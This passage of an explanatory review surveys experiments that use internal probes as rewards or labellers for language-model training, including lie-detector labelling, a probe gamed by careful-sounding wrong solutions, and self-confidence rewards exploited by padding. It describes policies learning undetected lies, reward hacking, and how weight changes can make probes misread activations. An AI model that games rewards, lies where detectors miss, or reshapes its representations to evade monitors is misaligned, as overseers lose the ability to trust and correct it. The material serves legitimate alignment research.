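This happened because the reward gave a probe score only to corrections and retractions, so a policy gained nothing by maintaining a claim. The reward probes' training data also consisted only of passages about real hallucinations, so it didn't establish what score an unnecessary retraction should get. Since 85% to 88% of flagged claims were hallucinations, a policy that revised every flagged claim did well on average.

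Training clearly raised the reward here while making part of the behaviour worse. This happened because of what the reward left out, and it doesn't require any overlap between features. The headline figure already accounts for the damage, but the same habit would do much more harm with a monitor that raised more false alarms.

The habit can also make an answer incoherent. In one example, the policy wrote about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. It first corrected a mistake about the facts, but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then went on discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

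### Do the probes still work after training?

The reward probes can also choose between several attempts by the original, untrained model. A majority vote among the attempts first decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the attempt with the highest probe score is then picked from those that chose the winning action. With one attempt, the original Gemma resolved 17% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught. This share rose each time the number of attempts doubled, reaching 34% at 256 attempts. With Gemma's own ratings in place of the probe scores, it reached only 22%. The probes' lead was about 13 points according to the paper's table, compared with nearly 15 in its text.

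This range shows no sign of over-optimization, but best-of-256 sampling can make an output at most 256 times as likely. Reinforcement learning went further, with a single attempt by the trained policy resolving about 52% of the hallucinations caught, more than the best of 256 attempts by the original policy.

The monitoring probes also continued to work after training. On answers that the trained policy wrote without inserted corrections, 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations (their precision), and they caught 61% of all hallucinations (their recall). With corrections inserted, precision was 85% and recall was 56%. Before training, recall was about 62%. This is encouraging for monitoring models after training, but the reward did not depend on whether a claim escaped detection, so training put little pressure on the policy to evade these two probes.

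A more direct test used the reward probes, whose scores the policy did learn to raise. Prasad and colleagues used these probes to pick the best of 32 attempts, once with activations from the frozen original model and once with activations from the trained policy. Selection resolved about 55% of the hallucinations caught in both cases. The researchers conclude that training preserved the probes' ranking of the attempts, so a developer can run the probes on the policy itself and avoid keeping a second model in memory.

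The test is less sensitive than it looks, because a single attempt succeeded 52% of the time and probes that ranked the attempts at random would have scored only about three points lower. Comparing the readings for each passage directly would better measure how much the representations had changed.

### What the frozen reader leaves open

In their blog post, Prasad and colleagues write that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't support this comparison, because with a frozen reader only changes in the text could raise the reward. They did not train a policy against a live reader, so nobody knows whether that would have gone worse in the same setting, or by how much. The arguments for and against freezing the reader depend on other experiments.

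The result shows that a policy trained against fixed probes can improve for a while without finding an easy exploit in the text. The policy had nearly 12 million scored attempts in which to find one, from 360 steps with 32,768 passages each. But the share of hallucinations that it fixed was still rising when training stopped, and Prasad and colleagues warn that further optimization might change the outcome.

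The KL penalty was also looser than it seems. Every 192 steps, they replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy, so the penalty only measured how far the policy had moved since the last replacement. They found a small divergence from the original Gemma, between 0.01 and 0.02 nats per token within factual claims, but they measured it in ordinary answers, not in the corrections that the reward had shaped.

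Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes learn to reward it and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, which would probably reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one that the policy had learned to exploit.

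The experiment did not measure how much of the rise in the reward came from interference. Gemini's grades show that the behaviour improved, which interference alone wouldn't achieve, but the results table doesn't include the probes' average scores. It would be useful to check whether 80% of the trained policy's passages that score about 0.8 succeed. If only 60% did, the probe score would have risen faster than the target property.

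### A correctness probe as the only reward

A student project at Stanford produced the opposite result. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a model with half a billion parameters that solves number puzzles. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses every number exactly once and equals the target. A short program can check the answer, so the true score is always available.

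They first trained the model with this program as the reward, then fitted a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe scored a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

They then used the probe's score as the entire reward. In a run that started from the model the probe was fitted to, 100 steps of training raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. For the first 30 steps, accuracy fell only slightly, so a developer who stopped there might have thought the reward was safe. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the score again reached 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

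In the second run, the model learned to write in the style of a careful solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy scored solutions from 0 to 7 by counting phrases such as "let me", "step by step" and "verified", along with other signs of orderly reasoning. In the model they had fitted the probe to, 15% of solutions scored at least 3, and the scores had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every solution scored at least 3 and the correlation had almost disappeared. One solution began with an orderly analysis of how to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, then gave (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

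The model seems to have exploited a correlated property, because careful phrasing accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. The evidence is incomplete because Yeung and Ramaswamy report no test of whether adding the phrases to a wrong solution raises its probe score. Something else that appeared alongside the phrases may have raised the scores. In the first run, the model also developed a different habit, giving many answers to the same puzzle. Nobody measured how much of the rise in probe scores came from interference in either run.

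At each round of training, the students updated the copy of the policy that the probe read to the latest version, so changes in the policy's representations could affect later scores. They also tested whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed accuracy. Before training, this had no more effect than pushing along a random direction. After training, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random direction at one strength, but lowered it by 5 points at a higher one. With about 100 puzzles per test, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

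It's unclear why this probe failed and Goodfire's didn't. The students used a much smaller model, a simpler probe and a KL penalty with a twentieth of the weight. The tasks also differ in how easily the policy can earn the reward honestly. Gemma can always retract a claim that it doesn't know how to correct, and a good retraction gets a decent score. A small model that can't solve a puzzle doesn't have that option, so imitating a good solution may be the only way to raise its probe score. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

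Two variations by Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that the rest of the reward matters a great deal. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, which is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. Accuracy on the first answer was 61%, compared with 58% for training on the program alone. In the other, they used the probe only to select which four of eight solutions the model would learn from, and the program still set the reward. Accuracy was 60%. Neither run collapsed, although the improvements were not statistically significant in their more cautious analysis.

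Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by other ratings, but these covered only legibility and relevance. A clear, specific but false correction would rate well on both, so only the probe's score could keep its reward low.

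## Labelling training data with a lie-detector probe

If a probe only labels existing replies before training, it never scores anything the policy writes. The policy can still learn from the labels which lies the probe misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this method at the research organization FAR.AI and called it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). It is meant to save money on careful reviewers, who can recognize a lie but are expensive. Cheaper reviewers may prefer a plausible lie to the truth. The developer pays for enough careful reviews to train a probe, runs the probe on the remaining replies, and sends only those it flags to the careful reviewers.

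### A reward for undetected lies

Language models wrote about 65,000 examples for the experiment. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the error, and the deceptive one denies it.

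Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the pairs to train a logistic-regression probe on the activation vector at the end of each reply, taken from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran the probe on the pairs reserved for training the policy and flagged every reply that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of lies flagged (the sensitivity) and the share of truthful replies flagged (the false-positive rate). The sensitivity was about 68% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at a rate of 1%. A sensitivity above 99% required a false-positive rate of more than 10%.

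A formula stood in for the human reviewers. It assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. The chance that the lie became the preferred reply in its pair was

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The setup itself therefore pays for undetected lies, and the highest-scoring policy would tell one in every answer. It is also simpler than real preference data, in which few pairs set a truth against a lie and reviewers care about whether a reply is useful.

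If the probe has sensitivity t, a policy that lies indiscriminately receives an average reward of 2 − 3t per lie, which is less than the reward for the truth whenever t is more than one third. At a sensitivity of 80%, the average reward is −0.4. When the sensitivity is above one third, a policy gains from lying only if it can favour the lies that the probe misses.

The average reward for a lie also explains why the method is appealing. Cundy and Gleave give an example in which 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and a probe trained on 300 lies has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Training the probe and reviewing the flagged replies takes about 18,000 careful reviews. If the developer used those reviews on randomly chosen replies instead, the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, so training would still favour lying.

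### Sensitivity and exploration

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama on the preferred replies. They then trained it further with either DPO, an off-policy method that uses only the labelled pairs, or GRPO, an on-policy method that uses the model's own new replies. Under GRPO, the model generated eight replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labelled pairs scored them. Cundy and Gleave used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge how often the final models lied, and its judgements agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

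With GRPO, the result depended heavily on the probe's sensitivity. When sensitivity was below about 70%, the policy could end up lying in more than 85% of its replies. It lied in 93% of replies in one run with a sensitivity of 57%, and in 8% in another with a sensitivity of 95%. DPO kept the rate below 25% at realistic sensitivities, and in a run with a sensitivity of 82%, the final rate was 15%. Even with less sensitive probes, DPO's rate never exceeded 65%, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study.

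The original Llama lied in about 22% of its replies, often when the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie. The 8% rate under GRPO is therefore an improvement on the original model, but a rate just under 25% is not.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the two methods to exploration, which means trying varied replies during training. GRPO scores eight replies to the same question separately, so the policy can learn which kinds of lie the reward model scores highly. DPO uses only one truthful and one deceptive reply per question, which makes it hard for the policy to learn what distinguishes a lie that the probe missed.

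The deception rates fit this explanation. A policy that learned only how often the labels favour lies would lie in 73% of its replies at zero sensitivity, with the rate falling linearly to 12% at full sensitivity. At 80% sensitivity, it would lie in about 24%. The DPO policies stayed much closer to these predicted rates than the GRPO policies did. But the methods also differ in other ways, including GRPO's use of a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

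Sensitivity matters partly because it determines how many examples of undetected lies the reward model can learn from. The 58,500 training pairs include about 17,500 undetected lies at a sensitivity of 70%, but fewer than 600 at 99%. Cundy and Gleave also trained a second kind of reward model directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1, which give more information than the choice of a preferred reply. With this model, the policy became honest only at a higher sensitivity.

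The change from honesty to deception was also surprisingly abrupt. When the probe's sensitivity was 88%, the second reward model recognized about 35% of the lies the probe missed, and the policy lied in about 25% of its replies. At 70% sensitivity, the reward model recognized more of the missed lies, about 55%, yet the policy lied in about 90% of its replies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone can explain the jump.

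The rewards may explain this. If the reward model gives a lie a probability p of being undetected, the lie's expected reward is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. This exceeds the truth's reward of 1 only when p is above two thirds. A small improvement in the reward model could raise p above two thirds for one kind of lie, and a policy that explores can then use that kind of lie in almost every answer.

A more sensitive probe would help, but sparse autoencoder features did not provide one. Cundy and Gleave picked 1,598 features whose descriptions contained deception-related words and fitted a classifier to them. The classifier scored a random lie above a random truthful reply 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the probe on raw activations. The raw probe also did better when both had only 300 labelled examples.

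### The strength of the KL penalty

Training with GRPO also included a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. When the probe's sensitivity was about 68%, raising the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of deceptive replies from a peak of 95% to about 25%. When sensitivity was about 91%, the weight made much less difference, because the model had few undetected lies to learn from. With DPO, changing β made no significant difference.

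The effect can be strong. Suppose that the fine-tuned model tells an undetected lie 5% of the time and the truth otherwise, and that the reward model reproduces the label rewards exactly. The best policy under the penalty then multiplies the odds of the lie by exp(1/β), so it lies 28% of the time when β = 0.5 and 99.9% of the time when β = 0.1.

A KL penalty reduced deception here, although in theory it can fail when a reward has heavy-tailed errors. It worked by keeping the policy close to a fairly honest model, so it would keep a policy just as close to a dishonest one. Cundy and Gleave also question whether developers of the most capable models would accept such a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models uses increasingly weak penalties.

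### How the probe's errors reach the policy

The probe is used only during labelling, and it reads the original Llama's activations. A separate reward model scores the policy's text, so, as with a frozen reader, the policy can raise its reward only by changing that text. The high deception rates are therefore not evidence of obfuscated activations, in which a model's internal representations change so that a probe's score changes but the behaviour it should track does not.

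The results are evidence that errors in a probe's readings can pass through a reward model. The probe misses some lies in the existing replies, and these lies get better labels than the truth. The reward model learns to predict the labels, including the mistakes. The policy then produces more of what the reward model scores highly, and repeats the probe's errors far more often than they occurred in the original data.

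The probe can still be useful after training. In the run that ended with 93% deceptive replies, almost all the deceptive replies had readings below the threshold used for labelling, but many of these readings were well above those of truthful replies. This pattern makes sense because the labels depended only on which side of the threshold a reading fell, so pushing a reading further below it brought no extra reward. A lower threshold would catch more of these lies but also raise more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

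Neither this experiment nor the larger one that followed showed whether the probe missed lies because of interference, correlated properties, or both. The reward model starts as a copy of the network that the probe reads, so it might learn to predict errors from either cause.

A small check by Cundy and Gleave gives some evidence of a correlated property, but it used only one example, so it can't rule out interference. They rewrote a lie in casual English, in Russian and in verse, and the probe still gave each version a probability of deception above 99.9%. They also found that the score depended on wording as well as truth.

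### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at FAR.AI with five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen-3 models. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that policies of every size moved about equally far from their starting points.

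With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. The 14% figure comes from a single run. The downward trend with model size was robust when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, and Qwen showed a similar trend at 90% and 99%.

For these figures, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if the probe gave it a probability of deception below 99.9%, whatever threshold they had used for labelling. In the first study, the 99.9% threshold caught only about 80% of lies. The more sensitive detector that labelled the training data would therefore probably have caught some of the lies counted in the 34% and 14% figures.

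Bigger models were also more honest before this training. The smallest lied in around 80% of their replies, partly because they made up content that wasn't in the background facts, while the largest lied in fewer than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues used regression to compare two predictors of a policy's undetected deception, the rate just before reinforcement learning and how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies to the truth. They found no clear difference between the two effects in twelve of fourteen sets of experiments.

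At sensitivities up to 80%, larger reward models learned the preference for undetected lies better, which by itself should have made the policies more deceptive, but the better starting point seems to have outweighed this. The regression doesn't prove causation, since model size could affect all three quantities. At sensitivities of 90% or more, reinforcement learning also helped, leaving the larger models with less undetected deception than they had when it began.

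The deception rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the second study told GPT-4o to count misleading omissions as lies too. Switching to the new instructions raised the measured deception rate of one 8-billion-parameter policy from 57.5% to 74%. A human reviewed the 33 replies whose labels differed between the two sets of instructions, and agreed with the new label in 28 cases. Still, GPT-4o with the new instructions matched human labels on only 86% of a separate sample of 50 replies.

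All the main measurements used probes on the original models' activations, which could have missed a change in how the policies represented lies. To check this, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes to the activations of trained policies with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The rates of undetected deception differed by no more than the usual variation between runs. This supports the reported rates, but the training never rewarded the policies for changing their activations, so the check doesn't show what would happen under training that did.

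### Moving the probe to other data

A developer who wants to use the method on a new task may have no labelled lies from that task. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained probes on two other datasets and applied them to the original conversations. One dataset, MASK, puts models under pressure to lie. The other, TrueFalseFacts, contains 612 simple statements in the style that Marks and Tegmark used. In a blog post, Hollinsworth and colleagues give the resulting false-positive rates at a sensitivity of 90%:

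| Training data for the probe | Truthful replies flagged, Llama | Truthful replies flagged, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of conversations | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not given |

The policies trained with these probes had similar rates of undetected deception to those trained with the original probe, because careful reviewers corrected the false alarms. The main harm was the extra work for these reviewers, who would have to check at least 430 out of 1,000 truthful replies from Qwen's training data instead of 19. The comparison also fixes the sensitivity at 90% on the new data, but a developer without labels for that data couldn't measure the sensitivity and might choose a threshold that misses many more lies.

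False alarms could do more harm in a version called SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged reply a reward of −1 without further review, so a truthful reply that the probe flags is penalised as much as a detected lie. Cundy and Gleave saw preliminary signs that deception rose again at sensitivities above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise, even with a transferred probe that flagged about half of the truthful replies. They suggest that the plainest truthful replies may still have earned more reward on average than ambiguous ones, but did not test this.

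A probe can also fail on the same questions if a different model writes the answers. The original replies were short and came from more capable models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on these replies but used it to label replies written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high sensitivity. Adding the model's own replies to the probe's training data lowered the false-positive rate. This matters for on-policy training in general, since a policy's writing may differ from the text the probe learned from.

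In a 2026 blog post, Anthropic describes earlier tests of lie detectors as discouraging and cites a 2025 finding by Kretschmar and colleagues that detectors failed to generalize across types of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same weakness in their own data. They usually instructed the models to deceive, but 4% to 9% of the lies in their test data came without such an instruction. Their probes distinguished instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but at the threshold used for labelling, they flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

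Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle and some revealed nearly as much as the truthful replies. The probe may still respond partly to how blatant a lie is, and instructed lies tend to be blatant. If a developer used it to label data in which most lies were spontaneous, its overall sensitivity could fall below one third. At 9% sensitivity, the average reward for a lie would be 1.73, so a policy would gain from lying even without learning which lies the probe misses.

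## When training changes the representation being read

In the lie-detector experiments, a policy could not raise its reward by changing its own activations, because the probes read only the original model. A probe that reads the policy as it trains removes that protection, because the same weights then determine both the policy's output and the activations the probe scores.

### The live-reader objective

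Let θ stand for the weights that training adjusts, h_θ(y) for the policy's activation vector on a text y, and π_θ(y) for the probability that the policy writes y. Suppose that w has its signs reversed, so that true claims get high readings, and leave out the constant b. The objective is the average reading of the policy's own texts:

J(θ) = E[w·h_θ(y)], with y drawn from π_θ

Here E means the average. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ, is

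∇J = E[(w·h_θ(y)) ∇ln π_θ(y)] + E[∇(w·h_θ(y))]

The term containing ∇ln π_θ(y) makes high-scoring texts more likely, while the term containing ∇(w·h_θ(y)) raises the score of each text, even if the policy writes nothing different.

A network can gain from this second kind of change without altering its output. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and w = (1, 0). A false claim has the activation vector (−3, 0), a true one has (3, 0), and the next layer uses only the first number. If training adds 10 to that number for every text and the next layer subtracts 10, every reading rises by 10 and every output stays the same. If training instead rotates all the vectors by 90° and the next layer switches to the second number, the outputs again stay the same. But both claims now have a reading of zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish them, although the network still does.

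More generally, training can change a layer's output from h to Ah, for any invertible matrix A, as long as it also changes the next layer's weights from U to UA⁻¹. The product is still Uh, but the reading changes from w·h to w·Ah. In a transformer, many later components use the same activation vector, so the weights of all of them would have to compensate. But training can make small adjustments to all of them at once, and the compensation doesn't need to be exact.

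With a live reader, training can also change the overlaps w·vᵢ between the probe and the features, which are fixed when the reader is frozen. For example, training can turn the direction of a common, unrelated feature toward w, which increases the interference on every text where that feature is active.

### Frozen copies and plain-number rewards

A frozen reader computes w·h₀(y), where h₀ comes from the frozen copy. Since θ doesn't appear in this formula, the gradient through the activations is zero.

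Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO offer partial protection even with a live reader. They treat the score as a fixed number and use it only to make the sampled text more or less likely, so the update omits the score's gradient, ∇(w·h_θ(y)). But the update still changes weights that help compute h, so the same text may get a different score in the next round.

| How training uses the probe | Does the gradient pass through the probe? | Can the reading of the same text change? |
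|---|---|---|
| Live reader in the loss function | Yes | Yes, and training pushes it up directly |
| Live reader as a reward | No | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen reader as a reward | No | No |

GRPO also removes some of the incentive to shift readings. For each prompt, it subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so a shift affects the update only if it changes some answers' readings more than others. Adding 10 to every reading, for example, has no effect.

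*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, argues that a live reader used as a reward will mostly change behaviour. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of a policy's 32 attempts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are then honest, so training reinforces almost only honest behaviour. If the probe is in the loss function instead, the easiest change is to rotate a single direction, because removing the cheating may require changing circuits all over the network. The post cites one experiment in which a probe used as a reward greatly reduced cheating and lost only a little accuracy.

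The argument is convincing for the start of training, but less so once the detected cheating is gone. Suppose the probe misses 1% of cheating and the policy starts with 100 honest attempts for every undetected cheat. If both earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps that ratio. But cheating usually earns extra reward, which is why models learn it. If an undetected cheat earns an extra reward of Δ, its odds relative to honesty rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β), where β is the penalty's weight. The two become equally common when Δ is about 4.6β, or 0.46 for a β of 0.1.

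The frozen copy processes the policy's text with its own weights, not the policy's. If the policy develops an intention that doesn't show in its text, the copy's activations can't reveal it. A frozen copy is therefore better for detecting properties of the text, such as whether a claim is false, than properties of how the policy produced the text.

### Ordinary drift

A probe can also lose accuracy when the policy is not rewarded for evading it. *Honesty Is a Race* studied models that learn to bluff during reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The probe predicted whether the answer to a question was derivable, and its score was not used in the reward. The researchers fitted the probe to the original model and applied it unchanged to the trained models' activations.

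In ten runs that collapsed, the probe's average score for underivable questions was between +2 and +13. A positive score means "derivable", so the original cutoff would have misclassified a typical underivable question. But derivable questions averaged between +22 and +27, and the probe still ranked a random derivable question above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. In six collapsed runs on a harder version of the task, where the original probe was less accurate, it ranked them correctly about 90% to 95% of the time.

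Drift of this kind is a bigger problem for a monitor with a fixed threshold than for a reward based on ranking. A new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy, although choosing one requires new labels. If the direction rotates, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* found at some layers, the probe itself has to be refit.

Obfuscated activations are different because the training rewards them. Red-team researchers, who look for ways safeguards fail, report that they can train models so that probes on the models' activations stop tracking behaviour.

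A drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't show which of the two occurred. A useful control is to train a second policy on the same task without the probe's score in the reward. If the old probe's accuracy falls equally on both policies, ordinary drift is enough to explain the drop. Refitting the probe instead tests whether a linear probe can still read the information.

Prasad and colleagues trained with a frozen reader, so by this standard, their finding that the reward probes still worked on the trained policy is evidence only about drift.

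### The dispute over training on internal readings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, stated the classic objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that penalizing the unaligned thoughts a detector finds produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, author of a widely read AI newsletter, called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He says developers should train only on a model's final output and use interpretability tools only to detect misbehavior.

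Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about language models, unless the interpretability tools are good enough to detect any problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same failure. People feel compassion when they only believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must respond to activations inside a learned model of the world.

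Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. As a simplification, he treats desires as a linear function of beliefs, so if beliefs are an activation vector h, the value of a plan is u·h. Prediction errors train the weights that produce h, while rewards train only u. An interpretability tool can therefore read h and influence the reward, but the reward can't change h in a way that makes the tool misread it. In his words, "the loop doesn't close". Language models lack this separation because the same weights hold both beliefs and desires.

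Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026 that weakens the claim. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the second plan, but if the system happened to carry it out, reinforcement would make it more frequent. The system might also reach such a plan gradually, through intermediate plans that each earn a little reward. Separating beliefs from desires therefore blocks changes in the representation, but it doesn't block selection for behaviour that the reader doesn't detect. Freezing the reader doesn't block that selection either.

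Byrnes also concedes that the arrangement is not very robust in people. Someone who understands a situation perfectly well can still learn to direct their attention so that an unpleasant social reaction never starts. This weakens the connection between their accurate belief and the reward.

Some interpretability researchers defend studying such training without endorsing its use on the most capable models. They point out that all training optimizes some proxy, and that whether internal proxies are worse than behavioural ones is an empirical question. Some properties may be much easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. Gradient descent also tends to make the easiest change available, so a probe doesn't need to withstand every possible attack as long as improving the behaviour is easier than evading the probe.

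Critics reply that internal readings are valuable because training hasn't touched them. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the internals for hidden problems, but if they train on the internals, they can't tell whether good readings mean that the behaviour improved or that the readings stopped working. Critics also predict that companies will treat a useful method as harmless until someone proves otherwise. Defenders answer that interpretability includes many tools, so breaking one linear probe may leave others intact, and that researchers haven't yet shown any of them to be reliable enough to serve as a final test.

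Goodfire has become the main example in this dispute. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, and chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, defend the hallucination experiment in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. McGrath says that sending gradients through a probe is an extremely bad idea, because the activations "just skew around it". Their frozen copy prevents this. He adds that they could check the policy's claims using Gemini with web search, and he considers it implausible that the policy learned to fool both the probe and a stronger model with web access.

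That check is possible because hallucinations are errors of fact. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model is secretly scheming, which is one of the properties developers most want to read from its internals. McGrath and Balsam accept much of this. They wouldn't currently use the method on a frontier model or to reduce deception, and McGrath says developers would first need to show that auditors could find problems at least as well as before. He also says that when training went on too long, the policy became incoherent before it subverted the probe, so they stopped. The probe therefore did not prevent over-optimization in that case.

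Critics also worry that Goodfire, because it sells interpretability-based training, will end up helping frontier developers use it. Balsam replies that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so destroying the ability to monitor models would destroy one of its own products. McGrath says the company withholds some of its methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case they turn out to be dangerous. That is defensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to test the claim that those methods leave monitoring intact.

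*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a compromise in which developers could train on internal readings only if they did no capability training during or after that step. Otherwise, the model might relearn the bad behaviour in a less visible form. Developers would also run their safety evaluations on the version from before this step and make that version equally available. Auditors could then examine an untouched model, but they wouldn't find any problems that training on the readings had introduced.

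### Is a frozen scorer enough?

A direct comparison of fixed and updated scorers comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Their method, Intuitor, trains a model on maths problems with its own confidence as the only reward. For each token, they measure how far the model's predicted probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and then they average over the answer:

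self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(uniform ‖ predicted)

This measures confidence in the output. It doesn't read a feature direction, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

In one run, a fixed copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. In the other run, the policy scored its own answers as it was updated, and training remained stable.

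The exploit plausibly works because self-certainty is averaged over tokens. If 300 tokens of difficult reasoning average 12 and the policy adds 300 easy tokens that average 16, the score rises to 14 without any improvement in the reasoning. The fixed scorer prevented the policy from changing how a given text was scored, but the policy still found text that scored higher, so freezing the scorer is not enough in general to prevent exploits.

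Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation, but later results make this doubtful. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also trained models with Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. For two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy fell to zero. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned Intuitor as carefully, but these runs still show that an updated scorer can fail completely.

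Some of their other results fit the averaging explanation. Rewarding only the most confident tenth of an answer's tokens produced fast early gains, then a steep decline. Rewarding only the least confident tenth, which padding the answer with easy tokens does little to improve, kept more of the early gains.

The length of training may also matter. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. Accuracy rose and then fell in almost every setting. Self-certainty was one of the two slowest to degrade and did not collapse within one pass through the data. A longer run with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. Zhao and colleagues report stable training for two passes, so they may have stopped too early to see a decline.

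He et al. argue that such rewards mainly strengthen whatever a model already prefers. When they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a different measure of confidence as the reward, its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three. A scorer that is updated along with the policy can't correct a confident mistake, because it grows more confident in the mistake as the policy does.

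The appendix of the original paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the standard recipe solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and did so more often as training continued. This resembles the exploit of the fixed scorer, although here the scorer was updating. Zhao and colleagues stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem.

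The same paper also tested whether passing gradients through the score matters. When Zhao and colleagues put self-certainty directly into the loss function, it rose quickly and accuracy improved at first, but then the model collapsed. Training was stable when they used policy gradients instead. This supports using the score as a reward without passing gradients through it, but the result may not carry over to probes. Training directly on confidence changes the output probabilities, whereas training directly on a probe's reading can leave them unchanged.

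Work on other rewards also suggests that a frozen scorer's reliability depends on what it has learned. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained agents on frozen reward models in simple simulated tasks. Freezing was enough when the reward model already captured the true reward, but the agents exploited reward models that didn't.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write useful training tasks, combines a frozen reader with other safeguards. A separate check rejects invalid tasks before the probe's score counts. The researchers also tried optimizing for the worst case among several probes, to keep the policy from exploiting the quirks of a single probe or writing about only a few topics. Several probes on the same activations would still share some errors, particularly if their directions are similar.

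### Retraining the probe

Refitting a probe on the policy's current activations corrects for ordinary drift, as long as the information remains linearly readable. But refitting repeatedly during training may do more harm than good. If a policy learns to evade one fixed probe, a new probe fitted by an auditor after training may still find the property. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps and keeps rewarding the score, training pushes the policy to evade each new probe as well. The policy may end up with representations that no linear probe can read, including one the auditor fits after training.

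A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests making the refit part of the gradient calculation. For instance, training could recompute a difference-of-averages probe from labelled statements at every step:

w_θ = average h_θ(true) − average h_θ(false)

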